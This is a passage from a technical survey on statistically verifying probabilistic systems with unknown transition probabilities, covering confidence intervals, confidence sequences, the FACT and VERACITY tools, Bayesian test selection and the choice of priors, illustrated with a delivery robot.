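*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a Clopper–Pearson interval can't prove that a transition is absent, however many observations there are. If a robot never crashes in testing, for example, the interval's upper bound on its crash probability is still above zero.

Without further assumptions, a guarantee is impossible in general for properties with no time limit. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually succeeding is 1 if heads is possible at all and 0 if it isn't, and we can't tell which from any finite run of tails.

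Engineers therefore have to know which transitions exist, or at least a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every transition that exists. If they know only p_min, they can add up the lower ends of the intervals for the outcomes they have seen. Once the total exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome. A single suspected transition can be checked more quickly. For example, if a crash must have a probability of at least 0.01 whenever it is possible, then 299 attempts without one rule it out with 95% confidence.

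### FACT

The tool FACT, from Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues' 2015 paper on confidence intervals, uses an algebraic formula for the property's probability instead of dynamic programming. PRISM first derives the formula, such as a/(a + b). FACT then computes confidence intervals for the unknown probabilities and finds the formula's lowest and highest values over those intervals, keeping the sum of the probabilities out of each state at one. The property passes if the whole interval between those values meets the required level.

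Calinescu and colleagues treat observations from different states as independent, so they multiply the states' confidence levels to get the overall level. With two states, a level of √0.95 ≈ 0.975 for each gives 0.95 overall. The levels can differ between states. If the formula depends strongly on one state and barely on another, it makes sense to accept a wide interval for the second to get a narrow one for the first. FACT searches for good levels by hill climbing, making small random changes and keeping those that narrow the final interval.

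The worked example is a web application that should answer at least 2% of requests without using the web server or the file server. The probability of this is the product of two transition probabilities, estimated from 5,884 and 3,174 observations. When the allowed error is split equally between the two estimates, the 95% interval for the product is 0.0195 to 0.0461. This includes 0.02, so it doesn't show whether the requirement is met. After 85 rounds of hill climbing to adjust the split, the interval is 0.0208 to 0.0449, and the requirement passes because the whole interval is above 0.02.

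The printed intervals for the two transition probabilities are about 2.2 times too wide, which is what one gets by squaring z. The paper's Wilson formula gives about 0.026 to 0.038 on these counts, so the requirement passes without any search. A smaller error makes the intervals too narrow for states with three or more outcomes. The printed formula applies the confidence level to each transition separately, and covering all the outcomes together takes a larger z. With both errors corrected, the lower end is still about 0.025.

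The proof covers a split that the engineers fixed in advance, but hill climbing picks whichever split gives the narrowest interval on the data. In *FACT*, Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016) recommend switching the search on when the required level falls inside the first interval, which gives engineers a second attempt after an inconclusive first one. The intervals from different splits overlap heavily, so the extra risk of error is probably small. Engineers can avoid this risk by choosing the split based on the number of observations they expect to collect.

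The 2015 paper includes two case studies on simulated data. In the web application, one requirement was that at least 65% of requests avoid both the database and the file server. With 10,000 observations from each state, it passed at a 94% confidence level but not at 95%. As with the Bayesian method, the amount of data needed depended on the margin by which the system met the requirement. A requirement met by more than 0.04 passed at 99% with 10,000 observations, while one met by less than 0.005 needed 100,000. Hill climbing narrowed the intervals by 3% to 14% on average, depending on the requirement, and took nearly all of the two to four minutes of computing time.

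The other case study concerned a wireless sensor network, whose designers had to choose how often the nodes communicate. The only unknown was the probability that a node receives its schedule. The point estimate from 1,000 observations was 0.794, which suggested that any period from 6 to 20 seconds would meet both energy requirements. At a 99% confidence level, FACT allowed only 8 to 14 seconds. The 14-second limit also fits a squared z, since the formula as printed would allow about 17 seconds. The true probability in the simulation was 0.8, at which 20 seconds does meet the start-up requirement, so the point estimate was right about that limit, though the designers could not have known this from the data.

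The 2016 tool paper added three systems. The largest model in the set had 13 unknown probabilities, and computing an interval took 3 to 32 seconds with the search switched off. Calinescu and colleagues report that requirements often appeared to be met under point estimates when FACT could confirm them only at a low confidence level. A later tool, VERACITY, also selects which further observations to collect.

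### One parameter in several places

An interval MDP cannot represent that two transitions share a probability. On the route through ten identical doors, the robot failed in three of the 1,000 logged passages, and it has to get through all ten doors with probability at least 0.9. If the engineers pool the counts, the 95% lower bound is 0.99227 for one door and 0.99227¹⁰ ≈ 0.925 for the whole route. If they instead give each door its own interval from its own 100 passages, with an error probability of 0.5% each, the worst-case probability for the route is 0.55.

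Pooling before computing the intervals removes most of this loss, because each interval rests on more data and the 5% is split among fewer intervals. Pooling doesn't help if a higher value of the shared probability is good for the robot in one place and bad in another, as when a security gate has to be open on the way in and shut on the way out. The worst case can then use a low value in one place and a high value in the other, as in parameter lifting. FACT avoids this problem when the probability appears as a single variable in its formula.

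Pooling also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. Schnitzer and colleagues handle probabilities that are related in other known ways. Their example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable channels. The probability of success at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known weights and θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' unknown reliabilities. Each transition's interval limits the possible values of θ₁ and θ₂, and only the pairs that satisfy all the limits remain.

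Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 at one position and 0.1 and 0.9 at another, and the data put the success probability between 0.75 and 0.85 at both. At a third position with weights 0.5 and 0.5, the success probability is the average of the other two, so it must lie in the same range even if the rover has never been there. An ordinary interval MDP would allow any probability from 0 to 1 at a position the rover has never visited.

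The confidence level stays the same, because if all the intervals are correct, the true parameters satisfy all the limits. But when transitions in different states depend on each other, the worst case can no longer be split into one small problem per state, and finding the best policy against it is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of allowed models until the problem can be split by state again, which keeps the bound valid but loses some precision. They report substantially tighter results than ordinary interval learning on established benchmarks.

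### Checking after every delivery

All the intervals so far assume that the engineers decide in advance how much data to collect and compute the interval once. In practice, they are likely to check the result as the data come in and stop when the robot passes.

With the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound at 95%, the robot passes the 0.9 requirement if it has no crashes in 29 finished attempts, one crash in 46, two in 61, three in 76, four in 89 or five in 103. A robot whose true success probability is just below 0.9 has at most a 5% chance of passing at any one of these sample sizes. But if the engineers check after every attempt and stop at the first pass, its chance of passing within the first 103 finished attempts is about 12%.

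The problem gets worse with more checks. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* proves that for the usual intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson, there are transition probabilities for which endless checking is certain to produce an interval that misses the true value. This happens because the estimate's largest fluctuations, measured in standard errors, grow without limit, though extremely slowly, while the interval stays the same number of standard errors wide.

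Many published algorithms collect data, compute intervals, solve the interval MDP and repeat until the answer is precise enough, using the full error allowance in every round. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists six papers whose correctness proofs fail for this reason. In *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Wang, Roohi and colleagues also recompute Hoeffding bounds at a fixed level after each new sample and stop once a bound clears the required probability. They note that their actual errors can be smaller than the set level because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The 2026 paper likewise reports no case of existing Hoeffding-based programs failing reliably. The practical danger is therefore greatest for engineers who switch to tighter intervals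 without changing the rest of the procedure.

A Bayesian posterior avoids this problem because a stopping rule that depends only on the record cancels out of it, just as the engineers' choice of tests does. Suppose they stop testing as soon as the satisfaction confidence reaches 0.95. If the prior is right, at least 95% of the robots that pass meet the requirement, however often the engineers checked.

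The 95% is an average over all the robots that the prior describes, so it doesn't limit how often a particular bad robot passes. With the uniform prior, a robot just below 0.9 would pass this rule within 102 finished attempts about 13% of the time, slightly more often than with Clopper–Pearson. Under this prior, few of the robots that pass are that close to the limit.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineers can therefore check the current interval whenever they like and stop sampling for any reason.

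The simplest way to build a guarantee that holds across repeated checks is to plan the checks and divide the error allowance among them. If the engineers check every 100 attempts and halve the allowance each time, Hoeffding's margin never falls below about 0.059, because the shrinking allowance widens the interval as fast as new data narrow it. If they instead make the allowance at check i proportional to 1/i², the margin shrinks to zero.

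A better method tests every candidate value q for the unknown probability. After k successes in n attempts, compute

M(q) = B(k + 1, n − k + 1) / (q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k)),

where B is the beta function. We can think of M(q) as the winnings of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against q at odds that would be fair if q were true. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that such a gambler ever reaches 1/δ coins is at most δ. The interval therefore keeps every q for which M(q) is at most 1/δ, or 20 for a 95% confidence level.

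For a uniform prior, M(q) is also the prior density at q divided by the posterior density at q. The interval consists of all values whose posterior density is at least 5% of their prior density. The method therefore uses a prior, but its guarantee holds even if that prior is wrong, and a poor choice only makes the intervals wider.

For the robot's 48 successes in 50 finished attempts, the lower end is 0.80, compared with 0.86 for a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for only one check. A robot that never crashed would need to finish 69 attempts to pass, instead of 29. In return, a robot whose success probability is below 0.9 has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

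The 2026 paper also tests a state's whole distribution of outcomes at once, which avoids a union bound over the outcomes. With a uniform prior, this gives a lower bound of 0.76 for the robot's three outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower value, 0.65, even though that bound is valid for only one check.

The paper's experiments compared 20 methods on standard benchmark models and counted the samples each needed for a given precision. A method's score is the ratio of its sample count to that of the best method on the same model, averaged over the models.

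| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Confidence sequence that tests whole distributions | 1.3 |
| Planned checks with Clopper–Pearson, new sampling procedure | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Planned checks with Clopper–Pearson, old sampling procedure | 5.9 to 19 |
| Reimplementation of the sound method from 2019 | 50 |

The paper summarises this as 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. Much of that gain comes from the sampling procedure, since planned checks with an ordinary interval already do almost as well as the best confidence sequence. The new procedure updates its bounds after every sample and uses them to choose where to sample next, whereas the old one works in separate rounds. The averages also depend on the paper's choice to score runs that hit the two-minute limit as twice the worst result.

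### What the two kinds of 95% assert

A satisfaction confidence of 95% applies to this robot, given this record. If the model and the prior are right, the probability that x is at least 0.9 is 0.95. This probability describes uncertainty about x, with the record held fixed.

A 95% confidence level describes the procedure. The true value of x is fixed and the record is uncertain. Whatever that value is, the procedure gives a correct bound for at least 95% of the records that such a robot could produce. Once the engineers have their record, their bound of 0.88 is either true or false, and 95% is not the probability that it is true.

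A confidence level is easy to mistake for the probability that a property holds. Calinescu and colleagues define their confidence level correctly, by what would happen if the procedure were repeated, but later describe the sensor network's requirements as "satisfied with probability 0.99". Their method uses no prior, so it does not support a probability of that kind.

The numbers often agree, which hides the difference. The robot's one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound would reach 0.9 at a confidence level of 0.888, and its satisfaction confidence is 0.896. This is no coincidence. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is what a Bayesian would compute after adding one imaginary crash to the record, while the uniform prior adds one imaginary crash and one imaginary success. (The engineers couldn't report 0.888 as their confidence level, though, because they would have had to choose it before seeing the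 data.)

The confidence level of a test and the Bayesian satisfaction confidence can also be far apart. Suppose that only one in a hundred of the controllers sent for testing meets the requirement, and that a test at a 95% confidence level passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Then 86% of the controllers that pass violate the requirement, even though the guarantee holds that a bad controller has at most a 5% chance of passing. A Bayesian who knew the one-in-a-hundred rate would report a low satisfaction confidence for most of the controllers that pass, while one who assumed that most controllers are good would wrongly report a high one.

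An inspector needs a confidence level to limit how often any unsafe controller is approved without trusting anyone's prior. An operator deciding whether to deploy one particular robot needs the probability that it is safe enough, which can't be calculated without a prior.

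## Which data should be collected?

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers can collect 20 more finished attempts and choose the traffic. The confidence that the robot is safe enough in both kinds of traffic is now 0.862, the product of 0.896 for heavy traffic and 0.962 for light. Twenty more successes in heavy traffic would raise it to 0.940, while 20 more in light traffic would raise it only to 0.892. No number of successes in light traffic could raise it above 0.896, the current confidence for heavy traffic.

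The value of a test depends on how strongly the property's probability reacts to an unknown parameter and on how well the engineers already know that parameter. If the parameters have independent posteriors, the posterior variance of a success probability f(θ) is roughly

Σ_i (∂f/∂θ_i)² · Var(θ_i | D).

A precisely estimated parameter adds little to this sum even if f depends on it strongly, and a parameter that f doesn't depend on adds nothing, however uncertain it is. The robot's success probability is a/(a + b), so at a = 0.48 and b = 0.02, a small error in b changes this probability 24 times as much as an equal error in a. The retry probability has no effect if attempts are unlimited, but it is the largest source of uncertainty if the limit is three.

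### Predicted confidence gain

Polgreen and colleagues choose tests by predicting the satisfaction confidence C that each would produce. Nobody knows the outcome of a test in advance, so they add its *expected* counts to the record. In heavy traffic, the posterior mean of the success probability is 49/52, so one more finished attempt adds 0.942 of a success and 0.058 of a crash. The posterior changes from Beta(49, 3) to Beta(49.942, 3.058), and C rises from 0.896 to a predicted 0.898. For an action α in state s, the predicted confidence gain is

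G(s, α) = |0.5 − C_pred(s, α)| − |0.5 − C|,

which is positive if the prediction is further from 0.5 than the present confidence, in either direction. Here it is about 0.0016.

To rank the memoryless policies, the engineers compute each policy's expected counts over a whole run of N steps, which takes N matrix multiplications, and then calculate its gain. They run the policy with the largest gain, update the posterior with the observed results, and rank the policies again before the next batch.

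A small example in the paper shows why it matters to evaluate whole runs. The first action leads to one transition with an unknown probability. The second leads to two transitions that both depend on the parameter θ₁, and the third leads to one transition that depends on θ₁ and one that depends on θ₂. If both parameters are equally uncertain and equally important, the third action is best. A method that needs less computation scores each step with the current posterior and adds up the scores. It gives the second and third actions the same score because it doesn't account for the second observation of θ₁ being less informative than the first.

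Ranking every policy takes a lot of computation, since a model with two actions in each of 30 states has about a billion memoryless policies. A memoryless policy also takes the same action every time it reaches a given state, so the robot's engineers could test only heavy or only light traffic within one run, whatever the early results were.

### The 2017 experiment

The test model had six states and two parameters, and the property required the system to reach a state called "complete" with probability at least 0.5. Only θ₁ affected the property, which held when θ₁ was between 0.369 and 0.75. Polgreen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing actions:

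- the memoryless policy with the largest predicted gain
- a memoryless policy picked at random
- a random action at every step.

All three used the same Bayesian inference, and each collected ten runs of two or ten steps. The score was the mean squared error of C, as in the 2016 experiment. Without any data, the uniform prior gives C = 0.381, so the squared error is 0.38 for a system that satisfies the property and 0.15 for one that doesn't.

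Away from the edges of the feasible set, the chosen policy had the smallest error, and its confidence varied less between repetitions. At θ₁ = 0.7 it converged on the right answer faster than either random method. Near the edge at 0.369, the error stayed high and its advantage disappeared.

The experiment shows that the method finds the transitions that carry information about θ₁. It provides little evidence about harder trade-offs, because the tests did not have to be divided between θ₁ and a second parameter. Polgreen and colleagues also ran the method on models with up to 1,000 states and found that how well it scales depends on the number of actions.

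### Putting the posterior into the state

A tester who can change plans as results come in needs a policy that takes those results into account. Wijesuriya and Abate get one from a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which each state combines a state of the original system with the current posterior. For the robot, one state would be "attempt, with 48 successes and 2 crashes in heavy traffic, and 30 successes and no crashes in light traffic". If the tester chooses heavy traffic and the attempt finishes, the next state has 49 successes with probability 49/52, or 3 crashes with probability 3/52. These probabilities are posterior means, so the new model has no unknown parameters, and an ordinary policy for it adapts to the results.

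The reward for a step is the change in the distance between C and 0.5. The policy should maximise the total reward over a run of fixed length.

The full model is very large because every possible set of counts needs its own copy of every state, so the search algorithm never builds all of it. It simulates runs from the current state and posterior, usually taking the action that looks best so far and sometimes a random one. After each simulated step, it uses temporal-difference learning to adjust its estimate of the expected total reward from each action, based on the estimate for the following step. The estimate is a formula with adjustable weights instead of a table, so experience in one state carries over to others with similar posteriors or shared parameters. After 1,000 simulated runs, the tester carries out the resulting policy on the real system, updates the posterior and searches again.

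Planning over a whole run helps when the informative transitions can be reached only through uninformative ones. For example, a robot may have to ride a well-understood lift to reach an untested door. The ride itself provides no new information, so a planner that looks one step ahead would assign no value to calling the lift.

### Three case studies

Wijesuriya and Abate first repeated the 2017 experiment, with ten runs of ten steps. Their policy had a smaller error than the best memoryless policy.

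The next model described a room with a fan that can be on or off. The property required the room to avoid a certain state for 20 steps with probability at least 0.35, and it held for parameter values up to 0.16. The adaptive policy again converged faster than the memoryless one. It also beat Bayesian statistical model checking, which had trouble with short runs because a ten-step run can't show that the room avoids the state for 20 steps. Statistical model checking converged faster with runs collected by the adaptive policy than with runs from the other policies, so the choice of data helped even without the parametric model.

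The largest case was a randomised consensus protocol, in which two processes toss coins until they agree. The model has 4,112 states and 7,692 transitions. The property required a probability of at least 0.25 that the protocol finishes with all coins showing one, and it held for coin parameters between 0.2 and 0.5. With ten runs of ten steps, the adaptive policy had a smaller error than two simpler ways of choosing actions. The 2017 method ran out of memory and hit the one-hour time limit. Wijesuriya and Abate estimate that statistical model checking would need runs of 1,000 steps or more.

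A hundred transitions can be enough for a model with 4,112 states because it has only two unknown parameters. A hundred tosses determine a coin's bias to within about 0.05, which is enough to tell 0.35 from the boundary at 0.5. The search's ability to handle a model of this size is more impressive than the small sample. In all three studies, the simulated systems had equal values for both parameters, so these experiments also don't show how well the method divides its effort between parameters of unequal importance.

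### What the objective rewards

If the engineers must declare the robot safe or unsafe and choose the more probable verdict, they are wrong with probability 0.5 − |C − 0.5|. Data that maximise the expected distance between C and 0.5 therefore minimise the expected chance of a wrong verdict, provided the model and the prior are right.

As a guide to the next test, however, the distance often gives no guidance at all. By the law of total expectation, the average of the possible next confidences is the present one:

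E[C_next | D] = C.

For the robot in heavy traffic, another success would raise C from 0.896 to 0.903, and a crash would lower it to 0.777. Weighted by their probabilities, 49/52 and 3/52, these two values average 0.896, so the expected C is the same as the current one. Both values are above 0.5, so the average distance from 0.5 doesn't change either. The average distance grows only if some possible outcome would move C to the other side of 0.5 and reverse the verdict. That would take three crashes in a row, which would lower C to 0.457. The true expected gain from one or two more attempts is therefore zero.

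The same problem arises when a company pays strangers to label images. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, maximise the expected number of correct majority verdicts. Suppose one image has two "yes" votes, another has one "yes" and one "no", and a third has a single "yes". One more vote has an expected gain of 3/16 for the tied image and exactly zero for the others, where it can't overturn a lead. They prove that a tester who always picks the largest one-step gain and breaks ties by list order will buy one vote for each tied image, then spend the rest of the budget on the first image in the list, however large the budget is.

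Economists know this effect from a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains that with finitely many options, each is best for a whole region of beliefs, so a little information may not change the decision and is then worth nothing. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* gives the related result that, when choosing the best of many identical-looking alternatives, it is often better to ignore some completely than to spread the measurements evenly.

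Expected counts avoid the zero by replacing the average over real outcomes with one impossible outcome, such as 0.942 of a success from a single attempt. Adding this result leaves the posterior mean unchanged but narrows the posterior, so the predicted gain measures how C would change if the new data agreed perfectly with the current estimate. The formula therefore gives 0.0016 for the robot, although the true expected gain is zero. It is a useful rule of thumb because it can still rank tests when all the true one-step gains are zero.

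The formula can also be wrong about which tests are worth doing. For a new robot with seven successes and no crashes, C is 0.570 under a uniform prior, but the posterior mean of the success probability is 8/9, just below the required 0.9. Narrowing the posterior around 8/9 lowers the predicted C to 0.561, so the formula gives one more attempt a gain of −0.008. In fact, a success would raise C to 0.613 and a crash would lower it to 0.225, so C's expected distance from 0.5 would almost double, from 0.070 to 0.131. More information can never reduce the true expected distance, so a negative gain is always an artefact of the formula.

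The principled solution is to plan several tests ahead, because such a plan includes the sequences of results that would reverse the verdict. Chen and colleagues show how to compute the best plan by working backwards from the end of the budget, but the number of states grows exponentially. As a practical substitute, they score each image by the better of its two possible outcomes instead of the average. They prove that with an unlimited budget, this rule eventually gets every label right.

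The Bayes-adaptive search of Wijesuriya and Abate also looks ahead, and it updates its simulated posteriors on sampled outcomes. But it still computes each step's reward from expected counts, so it keeps some of their bias. They decided against a single reward at the end of the run because learning from it would be slow. The planner could instead use the actual change in C after each sampled outcome. These changes add up to the change in distance over the whole run, so the planner would maximise the right quantity.

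The decision may also depend on a threshold other than 0.5. If the company accepts robots only when C is at least 0.95, the robot in heavy traffic needs ten more successes in a row to be accepted, and the probability of that is 58%. Those ten attempts are well worth making, although they would almost certainly leave C on the same side of 0.5.

### VERACITY

The tool VERACITY, from Alasmari and colleagues, uses confidence intervals instead of a posterior. It is meant for software whose components can be tested separately, and it spends a testing budget in rounds. After each round, it computes an interval from l to u for every required property and stops if all the intervals lie on the right side of their limits, or if one lies entirely on the wrong side. Otherwise, it scores each component j by

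Σ_i (u_i − l_i) / |limit_i − m_i| · Σ_p |∂f_i/∂p|,

where m_i is the middle of the interval for requirement i, f_i is the formula for the property, and p runs over the component's parameters. A component scores highly if it strongly affects a property whose interval is wide and centred near the limit. VERACITY divides the next round's budget in proportion to the scores, and the cost of a test determines how many tests each share buys. If one requirement looks likely to fail, the tool concentrates on it, since a single violation settles the matter.

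VERACITY's worked example is a system that monitors patients at home through three online services. One of the system's three requirements is that an analysis of the patient's data leads to a failed alarm with probability below 0.0003. VERACITY confirmed all three requirements at a 95% confidence level for a testing cost of 55,000, compared with 125,000 when testing was split equally between the services.

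Alasmari and colleagues then compared the two methods on 33 random scenarios for this system and 30 for an online shop, once with equal testing costs and once with unequal ones.

| Confidence level | Patient system: median saving, equal costs | Online shop: median saving, equal costs | Patient system: median extra cost of an equal split, unequal costs | Online shop: median extra cost of an equal split, unequal costs |
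|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,988 | 5,000 | 33% | 16% |
| 95% | 25,957 | 10,000 | 42% | 26% |
| 99% | 25,902 | 11,000 | 335% | 38% |

When all tests had the same cost, VERACITY needed fewer tests than an equal split in 70% to 85% of the scenarios, depending on the system and confidence level. The equal split sometimes did as well or better, usually by a small margin, either because it was close to the best division or because chance results led the heuristic to a poor one. Very large rounds also wasted tests because they left few opportunities to adjust the division.

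The score ignores how much the engineers already know about each component, though Alasmari and colleagues plan to add this. For a single requirement, the standard way to minimise the variance is to make the number of tests of each component proportional to |∂f/∂p| · √(p(1 − p)/cost). VERACITY omits the factor √(p(1 − p)), so it runs too many tests on components that almost never fail. It also divides by the cost instead of its square root, so it runs too few tests on components that are expensive to test.

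A more serious problem is that VERACITY recomputes its intervals at the same confidence level after every round and stops at the first clear result. This repeated checking can raise the chance of a wrong verdict above the stated 5%. The engineers could correct for this by dividing the allowed error among the checks. A budget of 150,000 tests in rounds of 5,000 allows at most 30 checks, so each could have an error probability of 0.05/30. Confidence sequences would need fewer tests. The sampling procedure in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* uses them and chooses, in each state, the action that currently appears to have the highest probability of success.

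### Exploring to verify and exploring to satisfy

A learning agent also has to decide which actions to try, but its purpose is to succeed at a task. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) uses a Bayes-adaptive MDP to train an agent on a task written in linear temporal logic, such as visiting two places in order while avoiding a hazard. Each state combines the agent's position, its posterior and a record of how much of the task it has completed. The agent is rewarded for progress on the task, so information has value only if it helps the agent succeed later.

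To choose an action, the agent repeatedly draws a model from its posterior and simulates what would follow. On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, it completed a task with a hazard in 99.4% of cases after 75 training episodes, while a model-free method reached 96.8% after 125. On a task with three places to visit in order, the success rate was 99.8% when the agent kept the record of progress during planning and 7.8% when it did not.

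If the delivery robot explored this way, it would soon favour light traffic, where its average success probability is 0.969, compared with 0.942 in heavy traffic. It would make more successful deliveries, but the engineers would learn almost nothing new about heavy traffic, and their confidence that the robot is safe enough in both would stay below 0.896. They could still use its records, because the choice of actions cancels out of the posterior.

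Exploring to verify has the opposite drawback, because it does not penalize failure. In Wijesuriya and Abate's reward, a crash counts only through its effect on C, so the planner may repeatedly send the robot into the situations where it is most likely to crash. This is fine in a simulator but has to be limited on a real street. Hau and Abate tried a simple safeguard during training, in which the agent takes its second choice if the model gives its first too high a probability of leading directly to a violation. After 40 episodes, this had reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7 (13%). The difference is about one standard deviation of either figure, and there was no reduction after ten episodes, when the agent had the least data about its surroundings.

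## What if the prior or the model is wrong?

Before the engineers have seen any deliveries, the satisfaction confidence C is the share of the prior that lies in the feasible set. For the delivery robot, C is 10%, because the uniform prior over a, b and r makes the success probability x = a/(a + b) uniform between 0 and 1, and the requirement is that x be at least 0.9. An engineer who picks this prior to be neutral therefore starts with a 90% probability that the robot fails the requirement.

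On longer routes, the prior confidence can be unreasonably low. If each of ten doors gets its own uniform prior and the robot must get through all ten with probability at least 0.9, the prior confidence that it meets this requirement is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

### Two other priors

Jeffreys' prior is a common default that favours values near 0 and 1. For the robot, it makes x follow Beta(½, ½). The engineers might instead count their experience with an older robot as ten finished attempts, eight of them successful, which gives Beta(8, 2). The record is still 48 goals and 2 crashes.

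| Prior for x | C before the data | C after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.896 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.20 | 0.935 |
| Older robot, Beta(8, 2) | 0.23 | 0.854 |

The prior based on the older robot gives the highest confidence before the data are included and the lowest afterwards. The data contain only two crashes, so the imaginary crashes in each prior matter a lot. The older robot's prior has two, the uniform prior has one, and Jeffreys' prior has half of one. With 4,800 goals and 200 crashes, all three priors would give a confidence above 0.999.

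None of the three is objectively right. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which concerns automated driving, notes that using Jeffreys' prior reduces the prior's influence on the result. But Jeffreys' prior puts more weight near a failure rate of zero than a flat prior does, which conflicts with the principle that someone who knows nothing should treat all values alike.

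### More outcomes, different prior

A uniform Dirichlet prior adds one imaginary observation of every possible next state, so its effect depends on how finely the engineers divide the outcomes. Suppose they replace "crash" with "hit a wall", "hit a person" and "fell down the stairs", without changing the robot or its record. The prior now contains three imaginary crashes instead of one, so C starts at 0.001 instead of 0.1, and the 50 finished attempts raise it to 0.62 instead of 0.896. If they divide "goal" into three kinds of delivery instead, C ends at 0.91.

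The problem gets worse as the number of possible successors grows. Suppose a state has 100 possible successors and the log contains 100 moves out of it, all to the same three states. Under a uniform prior, the other 97 states together have a posterior mean probability of 97/200, or almost one half.

Engineers can avoid this by choosing a prior for the question that matters and then dividing its weight among the outcomes. When outcomes of a Dirichlet distribution merge, their weights add. Three kinds of crash with weight 1/3 each affect x the same way as a single crash outcome with weight 1, so C is again 0.896.

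### When nothing has failed yet

The prior matters most for events too rare to appear in the record. Suppose a requirement allows a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and n independent trials produce no failures. With a uniform prior, the confidence that the requirement holds is

C = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^(n + 1),

which reaches 0.95 at n = 29,955. A procedure without a prior needs 29,956 trials, so the uniform prior saves exactly one. A single failure would raise the number to about 47,400. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* accordingly concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less test driving.

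Any larger saving has to come from the prior. With Jeffreys' prior, about 19,200 trials without a failure are enough. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three assessors whose priors, Beta(2, 20000), Beta(1, 10000) and Beta(0.1, 1000), all have a mean failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Before any test, their confidence that the requirement is met is 0.60, 0.63 and 0.83, respectively. To reach 0.95, they would need about 27,400, 20,000 and 5,000 trials. Priors with the same mean but different shapes can therefore lead to a fivefold difference in the number of trials needed.

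### In what sense the confidence is right

If the model and the prior are right, about 90% of the robots whose records give a C of about 0.9 meet the requirement. This property, called calibration, holds on average over the prior.

A robot that succeeds in 92% of deliveries meets the requirement and one that succeeds in 88% doesn't, but both are near the edge of the feasible set. With the uniform prior and 50 finished attempts, C would average only 0.58 for the first robot and 0.33 for the second.

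*Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (Belzner and Gabor, 2017) tested error rates in a simulation. An agent with a ten-move plan on a 10 × 10 grid had to hit fewer than three obstacles with probability at least 0.9. Each move failed with an unknown probability, which the agent estimated from ten observations. Their algorithm kept both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections within the intended 5%, while a version that treated the observed frequency as exact accepted too many bad plans.

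However, the simulation drew the true failure probability uniformly, as the agent's prior assumed, so it tested only the average case. Belzner and Gabor acknowledge that the error bound may depend closely on the prior. Their algorithm also simulates one run per posterior draw, so it compares the *average* success probability with 0.9. For the delivery robot that average is 0.942, and the algorithm would accept the robot at a required confidence of 0.95 even though C is only 0.896. They therefore observed the 5% in this experiment, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee it.

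Engineers can run a similar simulation with their own prior to find mistakes in their software. To check whether the prior is realistic, they need earlier systems whose success rates later became known.

### Priors from what people have observed

*Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* describes EPIK, a tool Gerasimou and Zhao built to derive priors for a model's transition probabilities from experience with the whole system. They took this approach because many people know how often a robot's missions succeed, but few know the probability that its arm will miss a fruit.

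EPIK first has a parametric model checker derive a formula for each property. Two rounds of optimisation follow.

1. In the elicitation stage, the experts describe the properties they know as probability distributions. For example, 200 past missions with an average success probability of 0.8 become a Beta distribution with the weight of 200 observations. A genetic algorithm then looks for priors on the unknown transitions that reproduce these distributions. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With several known properties, it keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on all of them.
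2. In the embedding stage, EPIK uses each remaining candidate to predict a property that nobody has measured, such as energy use. A cautious engineer chooses the candidate with the worst prediction.

Gerasimou and Zhao tested EPIK on a fruit-picking robot and a currency-trading system, with one to three unknown transition probabilities and 30 runs per variant. In a test where they could calculate the right answer, the mean predictions were within 0.004 of it. For the fruit-picking robot, the total divergence was 0.08 with one unknown and about 0.27 with two or three. Two standard genetic algorithms did about equally well, and both clearly outperformed a third optimisation method.

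The paper's three candidate priors for the robot's probability of retrying after a miss are each worth only about 10 to 14 observations, although the experts' knowledge came from 200 missions. This is reasonable because, at the system's true values, raising the retry probability by 0.10 raises the success probability by less than 0.03. The 200 missions therefore provide about as much information on retries as 15 direct observations would.

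When Gerasimou and Zhao gave EPIK contradictory expert opinions, the divergence stayed high and fluctuated between generations of the genetic algorithm. Engineers can use this as a warning to go back to the experts. But if the experts agree and are all wrong, the priors will be wrong too. Gerasimou and Zhao make their results conditional on correct expert knowledge and a correct model structure. If missions have already informed the priors, engineers shouldn't also use them as data, because that would count them twice.

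### Priors that experts only partly specify

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior from experts. They might state only that they are 75% confident the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. Many priors fit this statement, and the method reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of them gives.

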